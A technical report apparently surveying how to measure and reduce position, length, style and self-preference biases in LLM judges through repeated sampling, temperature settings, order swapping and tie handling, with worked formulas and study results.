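# Reducing bias in LLM judges at inference time: order swapping, calibration, references, rubrics and juries

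## What is an LLM judge, and how biased are today's judges?

An LLM judge is a language model prompted to grade the answers of other language models. Developers use one when a program can't check the answers, as with explanations or advice, because human graders are slow and expensive. A few groups were already grading this way before Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) named the practice and became the first to study it systematically, in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*. They collected expert votes on answers to MT-Bench, a set of 80 open-ended two-turn questions, and compared the votes with GPT-4's verdicts. Excluding ties, GPT-4 agreed with the experts on 85% of comparisons, while the experts agreed with one another on 81%.

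Zheng and colleagues also found that judges often change their verdict when the order of the answers changes, a problem the field has worked on since. When they swapped the order of two similar answers, GPT-4 kept the same verdict in only 65% of cases and Claude-v1 in only 24%. Developers can retrain the judge, which this report doesn't cover, or they can leave its weights alone and change how they call it or what they do with its output. For example, they can ask it several times, swap the order of the answers, rescale its scores, poll several models, or add instructions, a reference answer or a list of criteria to the prompt. These inference-time fixes also work on commercial models whose weights only the company can change.

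### Scoring one answer or comparing two

A pointwise judge reads one answer and scores it on a scale. Zheng and colleagues prompt their pointwise judge to give a short explanation and then a rating from 1 to 10. A pairwise judge reads two answers to the same question and picks the better one, or declares a tie if the prompt allows it.

A test item from *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff, 2026) shows what a pairwise judgment looks like. The user asks how far the assistant is from Paris. Answer A explains that an AI has no physical location. Answer B reads, "I am not sure how far I am from Paris." The prompt tells the model to act as an impartial judge, consider qualities such as helpfulness, accuracy and depth, ignore the order and length of the answers, and end a brief explanation with the letter A or B. The researchers also added a sentence claiming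 that 90% of people preferred B. Claude Sonnet 5.5 chose A, explaining that B wrongly implies that the assistant has a location and that the claimed preference is not a measure of accuracy.

The number of comparisons in pairwise judging grows quickly with the number of models. Comparing 6 models on a question takes 15 pairs, and comparing 20 takes 190. Pointwise judging needs only one call per answer, but it can miss small differences between two good answers. Zheng and colleagues also expected absolute scores to shift more than pairwise verdicts when the judge model changes.

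### Evaluator and source of reward

Most LLM judges are used for evaluation, where they rank chatbots, compare versions of a model or filter candidate answers. A person or a script then acts on the result. The other use is to provide rewards in training.

In reinforcement learning, the model being trained, called the policy, writes an answer, the judge scores it, and the training algorithm adjusts the policy so that high-scoring answers become more likely. GRPO, a common algorithm, scores several answers to the same prompt and rewards each according to how its score compares with the rest of the group. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) describes a set-up in which the judge marks each item on a weighted list of criteria as true or false. The reward is the weight of the satisfied criteria divided by the total positive weight, so an answer that satisfies criteria worth 3 and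 2 points out of 8 earns 0.625. The judge may also write a detailed critique, but standard training uses only the score, as *LLM-as-a-Coach* (2026) notes.

A judge's errors have different effects in evaluation and training. An evaluator that overrates long answers misranks some models. When a judge with the same bias supplies the reward, it reinforces longer answers thousands of times, and the policy learns to write them. GRPO would cancel out an extra point given to every answer in a group, but not one given only to the longer answers.

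### Quality, bias and noise

Four biases come up often. Position bias is a preference for an answer because of its place in the prompt. Length bias, or verbosity bias, is a preference for longer answers when quality is equal. Style bias is a preference for particular formatting or manner, such as markdown headings and bullet points, when the content is the same. Self-preference is a judge's preference for answers from its own model or model family.

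A simple equation separates these errors from ordinary inconsistency:

score = quality + bias + noise

Quality is what the judge should measure. Bias is an error that recurs in the same direction across repeated judgments, and noise is the variation in a judge's scores when it judges the same item repeatedly. Suppose a plain answer deserves a 7, a heavily formatted one deserves a 6, and the judge adds 1.5 points for formatting. Single scores scatter around 7 and 7.5, so the better answer sometimes wins by chance. Averaging a hundred scores for each answer reduces the noise but not the bias, so the averages settle near 7 and 7.5 and the worse answer wins almost every time.

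In *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?*, Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) model pairwise judging. The log-odds that the judge picks the first answer shown equal the difference in quality, plus a coefficient times the difference in length or style, plus a constant for position. They prove that counting wins recovers only the sum of quality and the length or style preference, however many comparisons are collected. If long answers keep winning, an evaluator can't tell from the verdicts alone whether they are better or the judge just prefers length. On real judges, 26 times as many comparisons added no information about how much each contributed. Separating the two requires outside information, such as human labels or the same content written at two lengths. Position bias can be separated without it, because an evaluator can always show the same two answers in the opposite order.

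*CyclicJudge* (2026) splits the variance of an average score into noise terms, which shrink as data accumulates, and a judge-bias term, which shrinks only as more of the available judges are used. More calls to the same judges therefore reduce only the noise. The calculation measures each judge's bias relative to the whole panel's average, so it does not capture a bias that all the judges share.

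### How researchers measure a judge

Raw agreement, or exact match, is the share of items on which the judge and a human give the same label. It is easy to read and easy to inflate, since two graders who guess will also agree some of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each grader uses each label. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

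If a judge and a human agree on 90 of 100 comparisons and each picks answer A half the time, chance agreement is 0.5 and kappa is (0.9 − 0.5) / 0.5 = 0.8. If each picks A in 90 of the 100, chance agreement rises to 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, and the same 90% agreement gives a kappa of 0.44. Kappa can therefore look poor on a lopsided test set even when the judge makes few mistakes, and *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) leaves it out for that reason.

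Two more measures need no human labels. The position flip rate is the share of items on which the verdict changes when the two answers swap places. Test-retest reliability is how consistently a judge repeats its verdicts when it is given the same items again in the same form. A judge that always picked the first answer would have perfect test-retest reliability, so a high value shows only that the verdicts contain little noise.

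### How biased are current judges?

In the broadest measurement, *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) ran 21 judges from nine providers on three benchmarks in March and April 2026 and gathered about 541,000 judgments. The benchmarks were MT-Bench (2,391 comparisons with expert preferences), JudgeBench (350 items with objectively correct labels) and RewardBench (2,981 pairs of a chosen and a rejected answer). All judges ran at temperature 0, the setting with the least randomness, with built-in reasoning turned off or limited where the provider allowed it.

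For position bias, Norman and colleagues showed each MT-Bench pair in both orders and took the distance between 0.5 and the share of wins for position A. The result ran from 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.192 for Qwen 3 8B. They measured length bias as the correlation between the difference in length and the verdict, and test-retest reliability as Krippendorff's alpha, a relative of kappa that handles more than two runs, over three to five runs. Six of the judges show how little these numbers track one another on MT-Bench:

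| Judge | Position bias | Flip rate | Test-retest | Length correlation | Raw agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.192 | 0.189 | 0.992 | 0.0011 | 81.0% | 0.406 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.125 | 0.122 | 0.988 | 0.0009 | 82.5% | 0.437 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.083 | 0.114 | 0.932 | 0.0018 | 83.6% | 0.457 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.038 | 0.035 | 0.977 | 0.0007 | 84.9% | 0.511 |
| Minimax M2.7 | 0.020 | 0.181 | 0.888 | 0.0004 | 82.8% | 0.430 |
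| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.004 | 0.038 | 0.958 | 0.0032 | 84.8% | 0.489 |

Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash are the two judges with both a reliability above 0.95 and a position bias above 0.10. They repeat their verdicts almost perfectly, including the biased ones. Minimax M2.7 has the opposite profile. Its verdicts flip nearly as often as Qwen's, but the flips go in both directions and mostly cancel, which looks more like noise than bias.

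On MT-Bench, raw agreement exceeded kappa by 33.8 to 41.3 percentage points for every judge. Norman and colleagues attribute the gap to chance, but chance can explain only part of it. Two graders using three labels (A, B and tie) agree about a third of the time by luck, and correcting Gemini 3.1 Pro's 84.9% agreement for this gives a kappa of 0.77, well above the 0.511 they report. The rest of the gap probably comes from ties, because their agreement figure excludes items that humans called ties, while their kappa seems to include them. This fits the 2023 results, in which GPT-4's agreement with experts fell from 85% to 66% once Zheng and colleagues counted ties. With the same correction for luck, 66% agreement gives a kappa of about 0.49. So judges and people seem to disagree more about whether two answers differ in quality than about which is better.

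A judge's ranking also depends on the benchmark. Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth of 21 by kappa on MT-Bench, with 0.465, but near the bottom on JudgeBench, with 0.283. Kappas ranged from 0.376 to 0.511 on MT-Bench and from 0.271 to 0.875 on JudgeBench, so MT-Bench barely separates good judges from mediocre ones.

The length correlations, none above 0.011, do not rule out length bias. Length and quality are mixed together in ordinary pairs, so the correlation does not isolate a preference for length at equal quality. In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) expanded answers to about 2.8 times their length without improving them, then subtracted the share of verdicts for the shorter version from the share for the longer. Llama 3.3 70B scored +0.44 and Gemini 2.5 Pro +0.40, though both had correlations below 0.003 in the larger study. Claude Sonnet 4 scored −0.12, a mild preference for the shorter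 version. *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark, also finds that Llama 3.3 70B favours longer answers, by 9.9 points more than people do.

The effect of length also depends on what the extra text contains. Xu and colleagues found that GPT-4o-mini always preferred an answer with authoritative-sounding but empty elaboration to a terse one of equal content, yet marked down obvious filler. Cheap judges in their set strongly rewarded elaboration, while Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.1 hardly did.

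Newer judges have improved most on position bias. Lukassen and colleagues tested five models from 2026, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5. To separate bias from noise, they sent each original prompt twice and subtracted the share of verdicts that changed on repetition from the share that changed when the answers were swapped. The difference was 1 to 6 percentage points for the five models, compared with 37 for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 21 for GPT-4o.

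Position can still decide close calls. Xu and colleagues fitted a constant for Claude Opus 4.8's position bias, using a single pool of 30 answers. It implies that when the judge must choose between two equally rated answers, it picks the first about 80% of the time. The judge still correctly identified the pool's five best answers, because a clear difference in quality outweighs the constant. Position bias is a bigger problem for weaker judges. Averaged over the judges in *PRIMEAPE*, the first answer had an advantage in all five languages and on all five criteria.

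Judges' sensitivity to presentation has not faded in the same way. Lukassen and colleagues took test answers from CALM, an earlier benchmark of judge biases, in which a model had rewritten each answer in a cheerful, sad, angry or fearful tone while keeping its content. One angry version opens with "Seriously? Do I have to spell it out for you?" When the better of two answers had such a tone, the median accuracy of the 2026 judges fell from 97% to 30%. Adding an invented citation to the better answer cut median accuracy from 67% to 31%. Neither drop is purely bias, because the rewrites may also have made the answers less clear, and it is reasonable to distrust a made-up source. Formatting provides clearer evidence of bias. Soumik found that all five judges tested preferred markdown to plain prose with identical content, by 0.10 to 0.76 on a scale where 0 is neutral.

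Self-preference is the hardest of the four biases to measure, because a strong model's answers may deserve the high scores it gives them. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) therefore subtracts a trusted "gold" judgment of the same answers from the judge's own scores. Controls like this have shrunk the effect. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) reran four well-known studies and traced an average of 89.6% of the measured self-preference to the judge's uncertainty about the item. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026), GPT-5.5 gave its own answers 5.78 on average and other models' answers 4.92, while Grok 4.3 rated its own answers lower than the rest. The apparent self-preference disappeared once the experiment controlled for other differences.

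*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) offers contrary evidence. It compares the rank a model gives its own answer with the rank outside judges give the same answer. On medical questions, every judge ranked its own answer higher than the outside judges did, and the advantage extended to answers from the same model family. Quality cannot explain the difference, because the answer is the same. The cause might be taste rather than favoritism, since a model presumably writes the kind of answer it rates highly, but either would raise the judge's own family in a ranking.

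## Does asking the same judge several times remove bias?

No, asking the same judge several times does not remove its bias. Taking a majority vote or averaging the scores only gives the judge's usual judgment of that item, whether or not it is right.

Suppose a judge has a 60% chance of picking the better answer on some item, and a developer takes the majority of five independent votes. The majority is right when at least three votes are right:

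10(0.6)³(0.4)² + 5(0.6)⁴(0.4) + (0.6)⁵ ≈ 0.68

If a judge is right only 40% of the time on an item, the majority of five votes is right about 32% of the time. With 101 votes, that falls to roughly 2%, while on an item where the judge is right 60% of the time, the majority is right roughly 98% of the time. With unlimited votes, accuracy on a benchmark equals the share of items on which the judge is right more than half the time, which can be lower than the accuracy of a single vote. For example, a judge that is right 90% of the time on four items and 40% of the time on six others averages 60% with one vote per item, but only 40% with unlimited votes.

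Votes from one judge tend to be much more lopsided than 60 to 40. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, sampled judges repeatedly on LLMBar, a set of 419 adversarial comparisons. The smallest judge, Qwen3-1.7B, scored 46.3% with one vote, 47.5% with three and 48.2% with five. A judge's errors on the same item had a correlation of 0.944 to 0.972 for the Qwen3 judges and 0.664 to 0.706 for the MiniMax judges. A correlation of 0 means a judge has the same chance of being right on every item, while 1 means it is always right on some items and always wrong on the rest, so extra votes change nothing. A formula that assumed independent votes missed the observed accuracy by a median of 7.8 percentage points, and one that included the correlation missed by 0.8.

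### Splitting the error into bias and variance

Buvanesh, Rouissi and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limits of Test-Time Compute for Self-Evaluation*, measured how much of a judge's error survives repetition. In their set-up a model writes 128 solutions to a problem and then scores them itself. Take any pair of one incorrect and one correct solution, and let Z be 1 if the incorrect one scores at least as high and 0 if it doesn't. The misranking probability p is the expected value of Z. Because Z can only be 0 or 1, Z² equals Z, and so

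p = E[Z²] = (E[Z])² + Var(Z) = p² + p(1 − p)

The squared bias is p² and the variance is p(1 − p). Averaging each over all pairs gives the two parts of the total ranking error.

| Misranking probability | Squared bias | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.09 |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 0 |

Variance is zero when the judge gives the same verdict on a pair every time, whether right or wrong, but squared bias is zero only when the verdict is always right. Bias here covers any repeated misranking, such as one caused by a mathematical mistake the judge keeps missing, not just preferences for length or style.

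Buvanesh and colleagues used two models, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3.5-4B, on problems from the HMMT mathematics contest, 131 programming questions from LiveCodeBench, and 100 logic puzzles from Reasoning Gym. They ran each scoring procedure 20 times and estimated p for every pair from the resulting rankings. As they used more compute for scoring, variance kept falling, while bias fell at first and then levelled off.

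The most detailed figures come from SCORPIO, which scores solutions in groups of four. Between the tenth and twentieth rounds of scoring, variance fell by 19% to 28%, while squared bias changed by at most 8%. By round 20, bias made up 66% to 87% of the ranking error. Extrapolating the fitted variance curve to unlimited rounds gives an estimated share of 91% to 99%. The accuracy of the model's chosen solutions levelled off an average of 14.3 percentage points below the share of problems for which at least one of the 128 solutions was correct. A stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, levelled off about 9 points below the equivalent limit when choosing among eight attempts at command-line tasks.

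Asking the judge repeatedly can lower bias when pairs are misranked only because the scores are noisy. Suppose the correct solution would average 7 over many scorings and the incorrect one 6, but single scores vary enough to reverse their order 40% of the time. Averaging several scores might cut the reversals to 10% and the squared bias from 0.16 to 0.01. If the incorrect solution has the higher average, the same averaging might raise the misranking probability from 0.6 to 0.9 and the squared bias from 0.36 to 0.81. Total bias falls as averaging corrects pairs of the first kind, until only the consistently misranked pairs remain.

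### What scoring in random groups changed

SCORPIO shuffles the solutions, splits them into groups, scores each group in a single call, then reshuffles and repeats. Each solution's final score is its average over the rounds. Scoring four solutions per call takes fewer calls per round, so more rounds fit in the same budget and variance falls faster. Bias was also lower than when the judge scored solutions one at a time.

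One HMMT problem asks for the smallest possible value of a product of three positive numbers. The answer is 1/576, but 67 of the 128 solutions gave 576 because they assumed that the numbers must be greater than 1. Buvanesh and colleagues had a judge score one of these wrong solutions 20 times on its own, and 19 of the scores were 10 out of 10. More solo scorings would presumably have repeated the error. When the judge scored the same solution 20 times in random groups of four, 17 of the scores were 1 or 2. One of these groups contained a correct solution and three wrong ones, and the judge noticed that the solutions disagreed and found the faulty assumption.

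On mathematics and puzzles, SCORPIO's best accuracy was 2 to 7 points higher than that of the strongest competing method. On programming questions, all the methods reached about the same best accuracy, and judging programs in groups of eight produced more bias than judging them in smaller groups, perhaps because comparing so many at once is harder. Using a better judge also reduced ranking error on Qwen3.5-4B's mathematics solutions, from 0.17 when Qwen scored them itself to 0.07 when GPT-OSS-20B did.

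### How large is the noise?

Noise can still be large enough to make averaging worthwhile. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) gave GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini 29 tasks, each with two good answers, and collected 50 pairwise verdicts per task and 50 pointwise scores per answer. Variation within questions accounted for 44.7% of the variance in the pointwise scores. A single score had a margin of error of about 1.2 points on a 10-point scale, while the average gap between the two answers was 0.19 points for one judge and 0.36 for the other. The 44.7% would probably be lower on ordinary test sets, because Yagubyan chose closely matched answers, averaging 9.3 and 9.4, that differed little in quality.

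On average, 13.6% of the pairwise verdicts differed from the judge's own majority verdict. Some of this may be position bias, because the order of the answers varied at random between trials. A single verdict matched the 50-vote majority 86.6% of the time. Reaching 90% took 3 votes, and reaching 95% took 11. On the 15 least stable tasks, reaching 90% took 15 votes. Yagubyan describes departures from the majority as incorrect outcomes, but the study has no human or objective labels, so the vote counts show only how many votes are needed to match the judge's own majority.

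Lail and Markham (2026), in *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques*, did check averaged scores against correct labels. On RewardBench 2, the judge scores four answers from 1 to 10 and must give the correct one the highest score. Averaging eight scores per answer raised GPT-5.4's accuracy from 71.7% to 81.5% at five times the cost, and most of the gain came with the first three scores. Part of the gain came from breaking ties, which count as errors on this benchmark and fell from 20.4% of items to 4.5%. Smaller models gained more, but GPT-5.4 nano was still 7.8 points less accurate than GPT-5.4 mini when both used eight scores per answer.

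Scores can vary much more between judges than between repeated runs of one judge. For *MÖVE*, a benchmark for the German public sector, Dalerci, Michael and colleagues (2026) ran GPT-4o Mini ten times on the same items and compared the spread with that between GPT-4o Mini, Llama 3.3 70B and Mistral Large 3. On a scale from 0 to 1, the standard deviation was 0.043 to 0.054 within the one judge, depending on the metric, and two to four times as large between judges, at 0.100 to 0.221. Temperature 0 reduced the variation between runs, so the ratio would likely be smaller at higher temperatures.

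When scoring whether an answer was faithful to its source, GPT-4o Mini gave the lowest score of the three judges on 90% of samples. It tended to mark an answer down unless the source stated the causal link outright, while Llama accepted reasonable inferences. Running either judge more times would not settle which standard is right.

### Why more test items don't help either

A developer might spend the extra calls on new questions instead of repeats. Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, worked out what this achieves, using about 350,000 judgments of chatbot systems (a model plus a prompt configuration) on a scale from 0 to 5. When the aim is to compare systems, the error variance of a system's average score is

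a/i + b/j + c/(i × j) + d/(i × j × r)

where i is the number of items, j the number of judges and r the number of repeated runs. The quantity a reflects systems doing better on some items than on others, b reflects judges favouring different systems, c reflects a judge's reaction to a particular system on a particular item, and d is the noise between runs. Repeats shrink only d. More items shrink everything except b, so with one judge the error can never fall below b.

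This caps reliability, the share of variance in average scores that comes from real differences between systems. For a single judge drawn from six current models, the maximum reliability was 0.798 on MT-Bench, 0.829 on AlpacaEval 2 and 0.918 on Arena-Hard. A conventional target is 0.8. Adding a legacy model, a deliberately weak model and a duplicate to the pool of possible judges lowered the maximum on MT-Bench to 0.600. In a smaller test with 11 systems, pairwise judging raised the maximum to 0.986, but a system won 8.6 percentage points more often when its answer came first.

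Even a reliability near 1 doesn't rule out bias. If all the judges prefer long answers, that preference counts as a real difference between systems. Length explained 13% to 17% of the variance between systems on the public benchmarks. On a set of news summaries with expert ratings, Anand increased the evaluation from 10 items and one judge to 50 items and nine judges. Reliability rose from 0.711 to 0.959, but the rank correlation with the experts rose only from 0.596 to 0.710.

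*Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (2026) compares judges' repeated verdicts with human votes on 23 pairs of systems for which people had a clear preference. With 25 verdicts, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite each reproduced that preference on 22 of the pairs. Claude Opus 5.5 failed to reproduce it on 8 pairs at any sample size tested, and GPT-6 Luna failed on 16. On those pairs, the win rate from the judge's verdicts either favored the other system or was too close to 50%. People's preferences are not always right, but more verdicts would not have made these judges agree with them.

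### What temperature changes

Lowering the temperature makes a judge give the same verdict more often. In Yagubyan's study, going from temperature 1 to 0 reduced the share of verdicts that differed from the majority verdict from 13.3% to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini, but only from 13.9% to 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini. Some variation remains at 0 because commercial services don't guarantee identical outputs.

More consistent scores are not necessarily more accurate. *Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features* (2026) includes a small test in which a judge scored 30 responses five times each. The standard deviation of its scores rose from 0.07 at temperature 0 to 0.59 at temperature 0.5 and 1.01 at temperature 1. The rank correlation between its average scores and the true levels stayed at about 0.88 at all three temperatures.

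Position bias also persists at low temperatures. In *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025) found almost the same amount of disagreement between the two answer orders at every temperature from 0.1 to 0.9. Norman and colleagues found two judges that were highly repeatable but strongly position-biased at temperature 0.

The benefits of averaging and low temperature partly overlap, so averaging helps less when the temperature is already low. Lail and Markham found that averaging eight scores added 9.8 points of accuracy at temperature 1 but only 4.6 at temperature 0. A low temperature is sensible for a single verdict, but some randomness is useful when averaging, because near-identical scores add little information.

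### Telling noise from bias

Lukassen and colleagues studied position bias by comparing unchanged repeats with swapped ones, and the same method works for any irrelevant feature. In *Bias in the Loop*, Zhao, Esmaeili and Fard (2026) similarly audited judges of computer code. They presented the same case twice to measure consistency. Separately, they added one misleading cue at a time, with the correct answer in each position. One cue described the first answer as a refined version of the second. On code repair, this cue raised Qwen3-4B's accuracy from 74% to 84% when the first answer was correct, and lowered it from 80% to 68% when the second was correct.

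For an ordinary evaluation, the procedure could run as follows:

1. Judge a sample of pairs twice with the same prompt, order and settings, and count how many verdicts change in each direction.
2. Alter one feature that shouldn't matter, such as the order of the answers or the markdown in one of them, and judge the pairs again.
3. Compare the net shift towards the altered answer with the net shift between the two unchanged runs.

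Suppose a developer reruns a judge on the same 100 pairs and 8 verdicts change, 4 in each direction. The developer then adds markdown to one answer in each pair, and 20 verdicts differ from the first run, 17 in favour of the formatted answer and 3 against it. The net shift is 14 verdicts, compared with zero for the unchanged rerun, which suggests style bias. If the 20 changes had split evenly, they would look more like noise. Running each version several times makes the comparison more reliable, especially at high temperatures.

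Before asking the same judge several times, the developer should turn off response caching. In Anand's study, a gateway initially returned a stored copy of the earlier response for 99.8% of the repeat calls, which made the judges look perfectly consistent. It is also worth varying the wording of the judge's prompt. When Yagubyan compared two prompts with the same meaning, the majority verdict changed in 5 of 20 cases.

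This procedure finds only biases linked to a feature the developer thinks to alter. It would probably have missed the wrong solution to the HMMT problem, which got a near-perfect score every time the judge graded it alone. To catch errors like that, the sample has to include items with known correct answers.

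## Does showing the answers in both orders remove position bias?

Showing a judge the answers in both orders stops position bias from favoring either answer. The bias still turns close comparisons into ties or very small margins, and swapping does not reduce length or style bias.

For two answers, X and Y, the procedure is:

1. Ask the judge to compare them with X first.
2. Ask again, in a separate call, with Y first.
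3. Convert each verdict from a position to an answer. "The first one is better" means X in the first call and Y in the second.
4. Combine the two verdicts.

Zheng and colleagues declare a winner only when the same answer wins in both orders, and call a tie otherwise. In *Large Language Models are not Fair Evaluators*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) have the judge score both answers from 1 to 10 in each order, and the answer with the higher average score wins. A developer can also average each answer's probability of winning across the two orders, either reading the probabilities from the model's output or estimating them from repeated verdicts.

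Zheng and colleagues also suggest judging each pair once in a random order, which takes half as many judgments as using both orders. Individual verdicts stay biased, but over many pairs neither system benefits from its position.

Wang and colleagues found a very large position bias when ChatGPT judged answers from ChatGPT and Vicuna-13B to 80 questions. Vicuna won 2.5% of the comparisons when its answer came first and 82.5% when it came second. They then compared swapping with plain repetition at equal cost. GPT-4 matched the majority human label on 60.9% of questions with six samples in one randomly chosen order, and on 62.5% with three samples in each order. ChatGPT's agreement rose from 55.6% to 58.7%. These gains are between one and three questions out of 80, so they are weak evidence that swapping improves accuracy, although it clearly balances the positions.

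### When swapping cancels the bias

Let q be the difference in quality between X and Y, and b the judge's preference for whichever answer comes first, both measured in log-odds. Then the log-odds that the judge picks X are

X first: q + b

X second: q − b

Average: q

Averaging the log-odds from the two orders cancels the position term, however large it is. Suppose X is slightly better (q = 0.5) and the judge's bias toward the first position is larger (b = 1.0). With X first, the log-odds are 1.5 and the judge's probability of picking X is 82%. With X second, they are −0.5 and 38%. A judge that always reports its more likely choice picks X in the first call and Y in the second, so the tie rule produces a tie. Averaging the log-odds gives 0.5, or a 62% preference for X, and averaging the probabilities gives 60%, so both averages favor the better answer.

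A judge like this produces a tie whenever the position term is larger than the quality difference. Averaging does better because it also uses the strength of each preference. Here, the judge favoured X in the good position more strongly than it rejected X in the bad one.

The two rules give more similar results when the judge's verdicts vary at random. In the same example, X would win both calls 31% of the time, Y would win both 11% of the time, and they would tie the other 58%. Counting each tie as half a win gives X an expected score of 60%, the same as averaging the probabilities. The tie rule therefore does worst relative to averaging when the judge is deterministic or the developer needs a verdict on a single pair.

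### When it doesn't fully cancel

Averaging log-odds is exact in this model, but averaging probabilities is not. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) derived in *OSCAR* that, when two answers are close in quality, averaging the probabilities multiplies the judge's response to quality by about 1 − D². Here D is the probability that the judge picks the first of two equally good answers, minus the probability that it picks the second. A judge that picks the first of two equal answers 90% of the time has a D of 0.8, so its averaged preferences respond to quality only about 36% as strongly as they should.

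Most real judges lose little sensitivity to quality when their scores are averaged over both orders. Across 15 judges, Liu and colleagues found that the median judge kept 93% of its sensitivity, compared with a model that accounts for position directly, but Llama-4-Scout kept only 54%. The loss matters when an evaluator combines several judges and gives less weight to those that seem poor at separating good answers from bad, because a judge with a strong position bias can seem worse at this than it is.

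A very large position term makes the quality difference hard to detect in practice. With q still at 0.5 but b at 4, the judge picks X 98.9% of the time when X is first and 2.9% of the time when X is second. The average of 50.9% still correctly favors X, but distinguishing it from an even split would take thousands of sampled verdicts. If the probabilities reach 1 and 0, the average is exactly 50% and no longer reflects the quality difference at all. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B comes close to this, choosing the first answer in more than 99% of the swapped comparisons that Liu and colleagues examined.

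Position bias can also differ from item to item. In the Spotify study *Adaptive Repetition for Mitigating Position Bias in LLM-Based Ranking*, Vardasbi, Penha and colleagues (2025) found a judge that favoured the first answer on 30% of the pairs in one dataset and the second on 33%. The average bias was close to zero, so subtracting one constant from every verdict would have corrected almost nothing. Other judges have a more uniform bias. In *BayesJudge* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 chose whichever news summary came second in both orders on 794 comparisons, and whichever came first in both orders on only one.

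Swapping corrects for this variation only if b is the same in both orders of a given pair. Suppose being first adds 0.2 to X's log-odds of winning but 1.4 to Y's, perhaps because Y has a confident opening that sways the judge only when it reads Y first. With q = 0.5, the log-odds for X are 0.7 when X is first and −0.9 when Y is first. Their average is −0.1, so Y wins even though X is better.

If b really is constant, an evaluator can estimate it without showing any pair twice. Cai, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *DIAL*, give a general condition for this, and three answers are enough to illustrate it. Show X before Y, Y before Z, and Z before X. Adding up the log-odds that the first answer wins gives

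(x − y + b) + (y − z + b) + (z − x + b) = 3b

where x, y and z are the answers' quality scores. The scores cancel and leave only the position term. Each comparison needs enough repeated verdicts to estimate its log-odds, or the evaluator can pool many such cycles.

### Close answers flip most often

The model predicts that verdicts should flip mainly when q is small. Shi, Ma and colleagues tested this in *Judging the Judges: A Systematic Study of Position Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025), with 15 judges and more than 150,000 judgments on MT-Bench and DevBench, a software development benchmark. They used three metrics:

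- Repetition stability is the average share of repeated verdicts that match the judge's most common verdict on the same prompt.
- Position consistency is the share of pairs on which the same answer wins in both orders.
- Preference fairness shows which way the inconsistent verdicts lean, from −1 (always towards the first position) to 1 (always towards the second). The published formula reduces to the share of pairs that lean towards the second position minus the share that lean towards the first.

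Five of the judges, all from 2024 or earlier, had these results on MT-Bench:

| Judge | Repetition stability | Position consistency | Preference fairness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.96 | 0.82 | 0.01 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.96 | 0.80 | −0.05 |
| GPT-4o | 1.00 | 0.76 | −0.12 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.96 | 0.70 | 0.06 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 0.93 | 0.59 | 0.32 |

GPT-3.5 Turbo gave inconsistent verdicts 30% of the time when the answers were swapped. Its fairness score still looks good because some of those verdicts favored the first answer and others the second, so they nearly cancelled out. A judge's overall preference for one position also varied with the task. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was almost neutral on MT-Bench but scored 0.22 on DevBench.

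Shi and colleagues found that verdicts were more consistent when the answers differed more in quality, while prompt length made little difference. Part of the relationship with quality comes from how they measured it. They estimated the quality gap from how far a model's win rate was from 50%, and they counted inconsistent verdicts as ties, which pull the win rate towards 50%. Comparisons between models of known strength are better evidence. When Zheng and colleagues had GPT-4 compare GPT-3.5 with the much weaker LLaMA-13B, 98.8% of its verdicts stayed the same after the answers were swapped, against 67.5% when it compared GPT-3.5 with Claude-v1. Wang and colleagues found a similar contrast. GPT-4 gave conflicting verdicts on 5% of comparisons between Vicuna and the weaker Alpaca, but on 46% of those between Vicuna and ChatGPT.

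### What ties do to a ranking

Rankings usually count a tie as half a win for each side, which pulls win rates towards 50%. Suppose X wins 30 of 100 comparisons, Y wins 10, and the other 60 are ties because the judge's verdict changed with the order. X's win rate is 60%. If the evaluator drops the ties, it rises to 75%, but that figure covers only the comparisons on which the judge was consistent. Judges with more position bias produce more ties, so the same two systems can look closer together under one judge than under another.

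A ranking often keeps the right order even when its margins shrink. For example, suppose three systems have quality scores of 1.4, 0.7 and 0, and a deterministic judge has a position term of 1. Neighbouring systems tie because their scores differ by only 0.7, which is less than the position term, but the best system beats the worst. The systems get 1.5, 1 and 0.5 points, which puts them in the right order. If the comparison had included only the top two systems, the judge could not have separated them.

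A tie caused by disagreement can also flag a question for human review. Wang and colleagues sent the 20% of questions with the most mixed verdicts to human annotators, which raised GPT-4's accuracy from 62.5% to 73.8%. The cost rose from $6.38 to $23.10, compared with $30 for a single annotator to label everything.

### Stopping once the order effect is settled

When the judge's verdict changes with the order of the answers, a developer can query it again instead of accepting a tie. The method from Vardasbi and colleagues starts with one call in each order and stops if the verdicts agree. If they disagree, it repeats both calls until one answer has more votes in total. If neither does after 24 calls, it declares a tie.

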